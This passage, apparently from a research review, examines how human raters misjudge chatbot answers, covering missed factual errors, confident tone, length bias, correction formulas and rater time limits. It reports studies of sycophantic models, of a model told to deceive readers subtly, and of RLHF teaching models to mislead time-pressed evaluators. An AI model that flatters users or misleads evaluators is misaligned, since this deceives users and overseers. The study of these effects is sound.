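Planted errors may be easier to spot than those chatbots make naturally. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes wrong answers of both kinds, and reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural. If the same is true of people, Wu and Aji's raters would do worse on natural errors than they did on planted ones.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used natural errors. They collected 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error:

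- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting as if the chatbot were a person
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a figure in the article
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues told them to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the response as a user.

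The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. In simplified form, their model is

overall score ≈ b₀ − b₁e₁ − b₂e₂ − … − b₁₀e₁₀,

where e₁ is 1 if the first group marked the first type of error and 0 if it did not, and b₁ is the number of points that such an error costs. A computer chooses the weights that best predict the scores. Hosking and colleagues used a version called lasso regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, so that any error type that barely improves the prediction gets a weight of zero.

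Six of the ten types kept a weight above zero. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four types occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so their zero weights don't show that raters tolerate them. But rarity can't explain the low weight of factual errors, because raters marked them in about 6% of texts and refusals in only about 2%.

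The people who scored quality may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded. The regression doesn't show which, because different people marked the errors. Those who marked errors also gave an overall score afterwards, and their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's did. This suggests that noticing errors affects the score. People who have just searched a text for errors seem to give them more weight, though some may have wanted their answers to look consistent.

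### How a bad impression spreads

Hosking and colleagues also showed raters some responses that belonged to a different prompt. If the prompt asks how to make sloe gin and the response correctly explains how to repot a fern, a rater should mark the response as irrelevant but not as factually wrong. The instructions included a similar case.

Raters gave the mismatched response the lower overall score more than 97% of the time and correctly marked it as irrelevant. But they also marked factual errors and self-contradictions in it more often than in matched responses. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a response and then find faults that fit it.

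Despite the instructions, some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". That misreading can't explain the result for self-contradiction, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question. Accuracy scores may therefore partly reflect a general impression, so a high correlation between them and overall scores is weak evidence that raters care about accuracy.

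### How a confident tone hides errors

A good impression can also protect a response. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about tone. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Two more instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some responses came with no such instruction. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results after leaving out refusals:

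| Instruction on tone | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd workers marked fewer factual errors as the tone of the responses became more confident, while the researchers found more. The crowd workers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. The cautious responses contained fewer errors, probably because they tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, but the crowd workers trusted them least.

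Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowd workers marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex responses and 5.1% of the simple ones. How assertive a response seemed also correlated with its overall quality score, at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether sounding assertive made responses seem better or whether good responses tended to sound assertive.

The researchers' own labels are the weak point. The researchers knew what they expected to find and could easily tell whether a response was cautious or authoritative, so they may have searched the authoritative ones harder. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. If they checked equal numbers of responses for each of the five settings, each of their percentages comes from at most 60 responses, and 24.6% and 12.5% would be about 14 responses and 6. The fall in the crowd's own rate from 7.1% to 2.2% is firmer,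 because it comes from several times as many responses and does not depend on the researchers' labels. That fall would be harmless only if authoritative responses contained about a third as many errors as cautious ones, and the researchers' checks provide no evidence of that.

### Agreeable wrong answers

Users' questions often contain a mistaken belief, which a chatbot can correct or go along with. Researchers call going along with it sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether crowd workers would choose the correction.

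Researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each one, five crowd workers saw a user state the belief and then chose between a response that agreed with it and one that explained why it was wrong. The workers were told little more than to choose the better response, and they were not allowed to look anything up.

The workers usually preferred the correct response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They were judging someone else's conversation, so they had no particular reason to want agreement. A user who holds the misconception might be more inclined to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

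Sharma and colleagues gave raters a hard test. They told a model to deceive its readers subtly, generated 4,096 responses agreeing with each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the correct responses this way. Ordinary chatbot errors are not deliberately deceptive, so the result shows what can mislead raters but not how often they are misled in ordinary use.

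Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable. One in the hardest group is that human diets are worse than they used to be because of processed and junk food. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of their items may be true, so a worker who sided with the user on one of those was not necessarily fooled.

They found a similar pattern in real training data, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from its crowd workers. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how each feature changed the chance that a worker preferred a response. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Workers were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative manner predicted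 their choice better than agreement did, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding about tone.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably help to make chatbots sycophantic, but recent work suggests that preferences contribute less than many researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models at successive stages of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

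*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that one form of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models trained only on ordinary text but present at every later stage. The two results are compatible because the later stages include training on example answers. Neither study tested raters, so neither affects the finding that crowd workers sometimes choose the agreeable wrong answer.

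### Why raters miss errors

Checking a fact takes more work than judging grammar, tone or relevance, which a rater can do just by reading the response. A rater who reads that adults can take 8 g of paracetamol a day has to doubt the figure, find the limit in a reliable source and compare the two. Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters look for shortcuts and so rely on qualities that are easy to see. This often works when judging people, since someone who knows a subject can usually talk about it fluently and confidently, but language models write fluently whether or not their facts are right.

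Paying raters a fixed amount per task also gives them a reason not to look up facts, since they earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of responses and report median earnings of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair (0.60 / 13 of an hour). In that time the worker had to read a prompt and two responses, consider a list of error types for each response and look up any doubtful facts.

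If effort is the obstacle, raters should miss errors that are tedious to check, even when checking takes no outside knowledge. Inconsistency with the request is one such error, because everything the rater needs is on the screen. With no instruction on tone, crowd workers marked it in 5.0% of responses and the researchers in 15.2%. A lack of subject knowledge, which a later section covers, therefore cannot fully explain why raters miss errors.

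A survey of chatbot users fits this account, though more loosely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, meaning content a model had made up. Of those, 58% named poor quality as the main sign of a hallucination. But people can report only the hallucinations they noticed, so the survey can't show how many well-written ones they missed.

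Carelessness alone does not explain why Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed factual errors. They were erratic, and their agreement with the graduates on the 200 shared comparisons had a kappa of just 0.08. But random clicking should shrink every gap in the ratings by a similar proportion, and only the penalty for major factual errors shrank much, from 270 points with the graduates to 66 with the crowd. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the graduates, and grammatical mistakes lowered a long answer's rating by 76 and 54 points respectively. The crowd workers were therefore paying enough attention to notice length and grammar. The raters who marked down mismatched responses 97% of the time were also paying attention.

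Poor instructions are a more serious rival explanation. Sharma and colleagues barred fact-checking, and Hosking and colleagues' raters could ignore accuracy when they scored overall quality. Better instructions can help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine answers and of answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning that the content might be inaccurate improved detection and did not significantly lower the ratings of genuine answers. On average, participants also rated genuine answers as the most accurate and answers with major hallucinations as the least, so lay people can detect some false content.

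But good instructions were not enough in the other experiments. Hosking and colleagues told their error markers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the markers still reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. Wu and Aji's crowd workers could see a definition of accuracy while rating, but they still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as correct ones. Instructions can make raters more suspicious, but raters still need time to look things up.

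### Newer models and rarer errors

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the chatbots that raters judge in 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages do not carry over. The explanation based on effort suggests that raters now miss a larger share of errors. As errors become rarer and better written, fewer should be detectable from surface signs, and raters who seldom find an error have less reason to keep looking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training models on human preferences made evaluators with limited time more likely to approve wrong answers.

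Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found similar leniency using a different method. They studied groundedness in summaries. The usual rule is that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In most datasets, people gave each summary a single verdict. Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence separately, then tested which way of combining those judgements best matched the human verdict. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the strict rule gives a score of 0, while an average gives 0.67.

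The average matched the human verdicts better than the strict score did for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. This alone is not conclusive, because a single mistake by a model changes the strict score more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to hold. They also had someone review 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had judged faithful, and the reviewer confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

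The summaries come from older datasets, so this new evidence about raters doesn't show how well they judge current models. It is still relevant, because most sentences in current models' responses are right. A rater who averages accuracy across claims would pass the paracetamol answer in the previous section, which has seven true claims and one dangerous one.

Rarer errors also make ratings less useful for comparing models. Suppose raters catch one wrong answer in five and wrongly flag 2% of correct ones. If a model gets 10% of 1,000 answers wrong, they would flag 38 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 18 are correct. If a new version gets only 5% wrong, they would flag 29, of which 10 are wrong and 19 are correct. The error rate has halved, but the number of flags has fallen by only about a quarter, and about two-thirds of the remaining flags are on correct answers.

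## Judging length: when a response is too verbose

Length is the number of words in a response. Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs, so a word count cannot measure it. A long response can also be detailed, if it gives specifics such as quantities and exceptions, or complete, if it contains everything the user needs. For example, a response that has three paragraphs on the history of a tax but omits the current rate is long, detailed and verbose, but not complete.

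Suppose a chatbot writes 300 words about sourdough bread, explaining what a starter is, outlining how to mix, prove and shape the dough, and saying to bake the loaf at about 230 °C. Nearly all of this is padding if the user asked only what temperature to set the oven to. But it is too short for a user who has never baked bread and asked for full instructions, from making the starter onwards. A starter alone takes about a week of regular feeding, and a beginner needs to know the quantities and how to tell when it is ready.

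### What a rater can judge without knowing the subject

One way to collect this judgement is a scale from "much too short" to "much too long", with the best score in the middle. Averages on this scale can be misleading. If half the raters choose −2 and half choose +2, the average is 0, the same as for a response that everyone thought was the right length. The scale also doesn't suit the response about the tax, which is too long in one respect and too short in another.

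Hosking and colleagues used an error form with one box for repetition and another for the wrong format or length. Guidelines can also tell raters to prefer the shorter of two equally good responses. This tie-break only works if raters can tell that the responses are equally good, so they have to know that the extra text in the longer one adds nothing.

Non-experts can easily tell when a response restates the question, makes the same point twice, ends by summarizing itself or ignores a word limit. They have more trouble judging whether a passage that says something new is padding, because they may not know whether the user needs it. For example, a user might ask what time of day to take simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and get a response that adds a warning about grapefruit juice. The warning is useful, though it may look like a digression, because grapefruit juice can raise the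 level of simvastatin in the blood enough to cause serious side effects. The same warning would be padding in an answer about pravastatin, a related drug that grapefruit hardly affects. A rater who doesn't know the difference will probably assume the warning is useful, which favours the longer response.

### Votes for longer responses

Most of the recent evidence on length comes from "arenas", which are websites or apps where people type their own questions, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The voters are unpaid and have the advantage of knowing what they wanted to find out. But most arenas do not require knowledge of the subject, so the votes are still a useful guide to non-expert preferences.

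Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs an arena inside its chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that a response wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it is 2,000 tokens longer. About 89% of the users had a college degree, so the preference for long answers is not limited to people with little education. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, though something else about the slower models could explain the preference.

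These raw win rates don't show that length itself wins votes, because better models may also write longer responses. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and controlled for which model wrote each response, as well as formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure. An increase of one standard deviation in a response's length relative to its rival went with 8.3% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%.

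The effect depended heavily on how long the answers already were. The same increase was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers (a 59% chance in an otherwise even contest), but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones (about 51.5%). Voters would produce roughly this pattern if they wanted a certain amount of information and cared little about length once they had it. Bias is still possible, because people may also find it harder to notice that one very long answer is longer than another.

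Clinicians choose longer answers too. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who had asked their own medical questions. The preferred responses had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Length no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for formatting, citations and which chatbot had answered, though the estimate was imprecise. About a third of the clinicians who explained their choices cited depth and detail, and fewer cited accuracy. These clinicians had the training to recognize useful detail, so their preference for longer answers is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

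In other medical data, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses to clinical cases were systematically longer than losing ones, but models that won more comparisons tended to do worse on safety-related criteria.

Varying length and detail separately is a cleaner way to tell a preference for detail from a preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with automated judges (language models that score other models' responses). In one test, the judge compared a response with an expanded version that was no better. In the other, it compared a complete response with a truncated version. A judge that chooses by length alone picks the longer text both times, while one that chooses by content should pick it only in the second test. Three of the judges leaned towards the expanded text and also chose the complete response at least 88% of the time, so they recognized missing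 content but favored padding too. Claude chose the complete response 96% of the time and leaned slightly against the expanded text.

The same design would work with human raters. Arena votes can't show whether people prefer length itself, because longer responses in an arena usually contain more information. Wu and Aji's experiment has the same problem. Their crowd workers preferred long correct answers to short ones, but a 100-word answer can include more advice than a 50-word one.

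### How training magnifies a preference for length

When developers train a chatbot with a reward model, its responses tend to get longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from this extra length, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences. Only the WebGPT results therefore show what happens with paid human judgements.

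For each set, the researchers grouped the responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. This shows how much responses of a given length improved. The overall average can rise even if no band improves. Suppose that short responses always earn a reward of 0 and long ones always earn 1. If training raises the share of long responses from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the only change is that the chatbot writes long responses more often.

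| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at the same length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, longer responses accounted for about 98% of the gain. This figure is rough, because responses more than doubled in length and few length bands contained responses from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues modified the training to keep the chatbot closer to its starting point, length accounted for about 85% of a much smaller gain.

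They also tried dispensing with the preferences altogether. In this experiment the reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

A response of exactly the target length scores 1, and a response half as long or one and a half times as long scores 0.5. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on this reward beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on human preferences. The respective figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

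Language models imitating human raters judged these contests, and they may also favour length. But length can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT chatbot, those responses won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than those of the chatbot trained for length. Training for length seems to have also made the responses more descriptive.

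WebGPT's human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 55.7% of pairs, but the scores of a reward model trained on their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most pairs, and that its confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy in predicting the raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. So a weak preference among raters can become a strong one in training, because length is easier to learn than whatever else the raters cared about.

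These experiments used small models from 2023, and newer reward models can favor concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose and 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise, picking it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 56% to 71% when it was verbose. Mathematics is a special case because a correct solution can be short, so this doesn't show that reward models now prefer concise answers when the question is about health or history.

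### Correcting scores for length

If length distorts a score, a statistician can estimate how much it contributes and subtract that contribution. The two best-known corrections both reuse the reward-model formula from the first section, with x in place of the difference in scores:

L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected an automated judge's scores for response length. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. This score was easy to manipulate by changing how much detail the prompt asked for. Against its own normal responses, the baseline model won 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

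The correction begins by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = L(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ).

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and d is how much longer its response is than the baseline's. Dividing d by its standard deviation, s, puts it on a common scale. The function tanh flattens towards 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The weight φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how differently difficulty affects the two models.

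The second step is to set d to zero, which removes the length term, and recalculate the probability for every instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a hypothetical model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, and since tanh(1) is 0.76, its chance of winning is L(−0.4 + 0.76) = L(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, its chance is L(−0.4), or 40%, so the model appeared better than the baseline only because it wrote more. Doubling the difference in length would have raised its uncorrected chance only to 64%.

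After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Chatbot Arena voters favor long answers too, so this closer agreement suggests that the automated judge had favored them even more than people did. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with human choices in 419 comparisons, and in 248 of those it chose a longer answer where people preferred a concise one.

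Developers can also exploit a correction for length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The formula then treated the losses as an effect of length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

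LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes. Arena rankings already used a Bradley–Terry model, which applies the same formula to the difference in strength between two chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a term for length:

P(A beats B) = L(β_A − β_B + w × z).

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the chatbots, w is the weight of length, and z is a rescaled version of

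(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the combined length makes the same 20-token difference count for more between short answers. The result is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text, then calculated the chatbot strengths and term weights that best fit all the votes. This can separate the effect of length from a chatbot's strength because the same two chatbots are compared many times, and the difference in length between their answers varies.

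LMSYS estimated w at 0.249. Suppose that A always writes 600 tokens and B always writes 200, which gives a ratio of 400 / 800 = 0.5, and suppose that the rescaling turns this into z = 2. If A wins 65% of the votes, the correction works like this:

1. A 65% win rate corresponds to a total of 0.62 inside L, because L(0.62) = 65%.
2. Length contributes 0.249 × 2 = 0.50.
3. The remaining difference in strength is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.
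4. Between answers of equal length, A would win L(0.12) = 53% of the time.

On the usual rating scale, A's lead shrinks from about 107 points to 21.

In the 2024 data, length had by far the largest weight, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. Controlling for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length may matter less in newer votes. In the Compar:IA data, bold text had a larger effect than length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected 795 votes on ten models, lists and bold text each had a larger effect than length. These comparisons are rough because the studies measured the features differently.

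### Useful detail and the cost of correction

The main objection to these corrections is that longer responses are often better. If a chatbot explains a tax rule and also mentions the exception that applies to the user, it deserves to win the vote, but the correction gives it less credit for winning. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a test of chatbot verbosity, cites research on automated judges which concluded that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information.

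If corrections mostly removed bias, corrected rankings should agree better with tests that have objectively correct answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement. Their raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. The correlation fell to 0.70 after they controlled for formatting and to 0.64 after they also controlled for length and language. The fully corrected ranking agreed less well than the raw one on six of the seven tests they used. Most of the comparisons involved fewer than 20 models, so the differences could be due to chance. Agreement with these tests is also a limited check, because a chatbot can be good at mathematics and still pad its answers.

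The correction still rewards unusually useful detail. It subtracts the average advantage of extra length, taking the same amount from every response of a given relative length. If one chatbot's extra paragraphs win more votes than other chatbots' do, the surplus still counts toward its strength. But a chatbot whose extra length is of ordinary usefulness gets no credit for it.

A corrected score estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote equally long answers, and a developer who wants to avoid rewarding padding may reasonably want to know that. The raw score is a better guide to which responses people like as they stand. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching the correction on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Publishing only one of the rankings would hide these large differences, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing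 both. They add that only an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed could show how much of the effect is bias.

### Length, accuracy and F1@K

Longer responses usually make more claims, and each claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a response with 5 claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁵), and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. A form with a box for "contains a false statement" therefore penalizes long responses even when the model is equally reliable per claim.

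Factual precision, the share of claims that are correct, doesn't fall just because a response is longer. It has the opposite weakness, which is that a chatbot can score 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, balances precision against the number of correct claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adopted it for an automated system that extracts the checkable claims from a response and looks for support in Google search results.

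The calculation starts with S, the number of supported claims, and N, the number of unsupported ones. K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full marks on coverage. Then

precision P = S / (S + N),

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1, and

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

If no claims are supported, the score is 0. This kind of average, called a harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a response can't make up for very poor recall with perfect precision. With K = 10, four invented responses would score as follows:

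| Response | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Medium | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Long and careless | 30 | 21 | 70% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Long and accurate | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The last row shows that F1@K does not measure verbosity. If the user needed only ten facts, the other twenty are padding, but the response still gets a perfect score. As with precision alone, adding true but pointless claims to the long and careless response would improve its score. Pleasantries and vague advice don't affect the score, because Song and colleagues' system extracts only claims it can check.

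The score also depends on the choice of K, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes as the number of supported facts beyond which the user doesn't care about having more. For each kind of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of facts in the responses of all the models they tested. If every model became wordier and K rose from 10 to 20, the medium response's score would drop from 0.90 to 0.60 even though its text stayed the same. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that the number of facts models typically include can't show how many a good response should contain, because that depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

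Their alternative is to retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them and have a language model rate each fact for relevance and importance. They calculate recall from this list as in the paracetamol example, except that a language model decides what is essential instead of a pharmacist. A weighted version gives more credit for important facts.

Jafari and colleagues used the unweighted version to compare six models on questions from 38 subject areas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8 claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4% of the facts, but the documents supported only 28.6% of its claims. GPT-4o-mini made about 5 claims per fact and covered almost as many facts (42.6%), and the documents supported 38.6% of its claims. Gemini's longer responses had less than two percentage points more coverage than GPT-4o-mini's, but ten points less precision.

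## The time allowed for each prompt

A response with 30 claims takes longer to check than one with 10, so the quality of a rating depends partly on how many minutes the rater gets for the task. The published figures range from 3 to 30 minutes, and nearly all of them come from workers or leaked documents.

### Reported allowances

The lowest figure is in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which reports that deadlines for auditing an answer from Bard could be as short as three minutes, based on documents that Google's contractors shared with Bloomberg. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and they did not need to do a rigorous fact check to rate helpfulness. One example answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated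 as a minor error. Another example concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, where a wrong number could cause serious harm.

The highest figure is 30 minutes per prompt, the limit TechCrunch reported in December 2024 for comparing Gemini with Claude, according to The Decoder. Bansal (2025) interviewed another Google rater for the Guardian report *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. She joined GlobalLogic in early 2024, and about six months later her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. The two accounts cover overlapping periods, so time limits probably varied between projects.

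Rachael Sawyer, another GlobalLogic rater, told Bansal that she had to complete dozens of moderation tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined in autumn 2024, was told at first that she had no time limit. Days later, team leaders were asking why she had spent an hour on one task, and within two months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

Accounts from 2026 describe similar pressure but give no time limits in minutes. A freelancer whom Bianet calls Victoria worked through a talent broker for a leading AI laboratory, which sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started. In the personal blog post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a job that included matching images and reviewing AI output. The software calculated his performance from the time he spent, and gave a task to someone else if he took too long.

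These are individual stories, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. But a survey of 160 data workers in the United States suggests that the complaint is common. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, more than half of the respondents who received an estimated time for their tasks said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union campaigns for better conditions, so it has an interest in the result.

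Google disputes some of the workers' claims. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who warned Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard "dangerous", told Alba that an AI system flagged raters for taking their time. Google denied this and said that its suppliers decide hours and tasks. It also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Google told both Alba and Bansal that ratings do not directly affect its models, but it did not give them a different figure for the time allowed. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

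### Seconds per claim

Suppose a rater has 15 minutes to compare two 500-word responses that each make 25 checkable claims.

The rater has to read both responses first. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. An earlier version of the paper gives an overall median of 5.2 minutes per pair. That covers reading and scoring but no fact-checking, so it is a reasonable amount to subtract:

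1. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds.
2. Reading and scoring take 312 seconds, which leaves 588.
3. Dividing 588 seconds among 50 claims gives about 12 seconds per claim.

Careful checking takes much longer. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three professional annotators in Japan each labelled 1,952 claims from AI responses. For each claim, they looked through up to ten web pages supplied by the researchers, decided whether the claim was true and recorded the passage they based that decision on. The 5,856 labels took 294 hours, or about three minutes each. At that rate, checking all 50 claims would take two and a half hours.

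| Time allowance | Left for checking | Time per claim | Claims the rater can check at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | None | None | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 288 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 588 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,488 seconds | 30 seconds | 8 |

The rows for 3 and 10 minutes are hypothetical, because Google's contractors reported those limits for other kinds of task. In the last two rows, halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 cuts the time for checking by 60%, since reading still takes as long.

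If two of the 50 claims are false, a rater who checks eight at random has a 30% chance of checking at least one false claim. A rater who checks three has a 12% chance. Raters who can tell which claims look doubtful will do better, but the errors they most need to find often look like the true claims around them.

Three minutes may overstate the time a rater needs. The Japanese annotators reread the whole response for each claim and had to document their evidence. Raters read each response once and can often check several claims against one page, though they usually have to find that page themselves.

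*MUCH* (2025), a set of AI responses for testing hallucination detectors, gives a far lower figure of roughly ten seconds per claim, based on annotators who judged about 350 claims an hour. At that speed a rater could judge all 50 claims in under nine minutes, within the 15-minute allowance. However, these annotators only had to mark claims as correct or incorrect. The sample that two of them labelled had about five claims per response, so a single search may have been enough to check most of a response.

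Another estimate comes from FActScore, for which Min and colleagues had biographies labelled at a cost of $4 each. If that was all pay, at $15 to $25 an hour, each biography took roughly 10 to 16 minutes to label, with Wikipedia as the only source. The rater in the example has seven and a half minutes per response, including reading.

A rater can therefore judge 50 claims in fifteen minutes if they already know them or can confirm them almost at a glance, but they can find and read evidence for only a few.

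### Whether more time improves ratings

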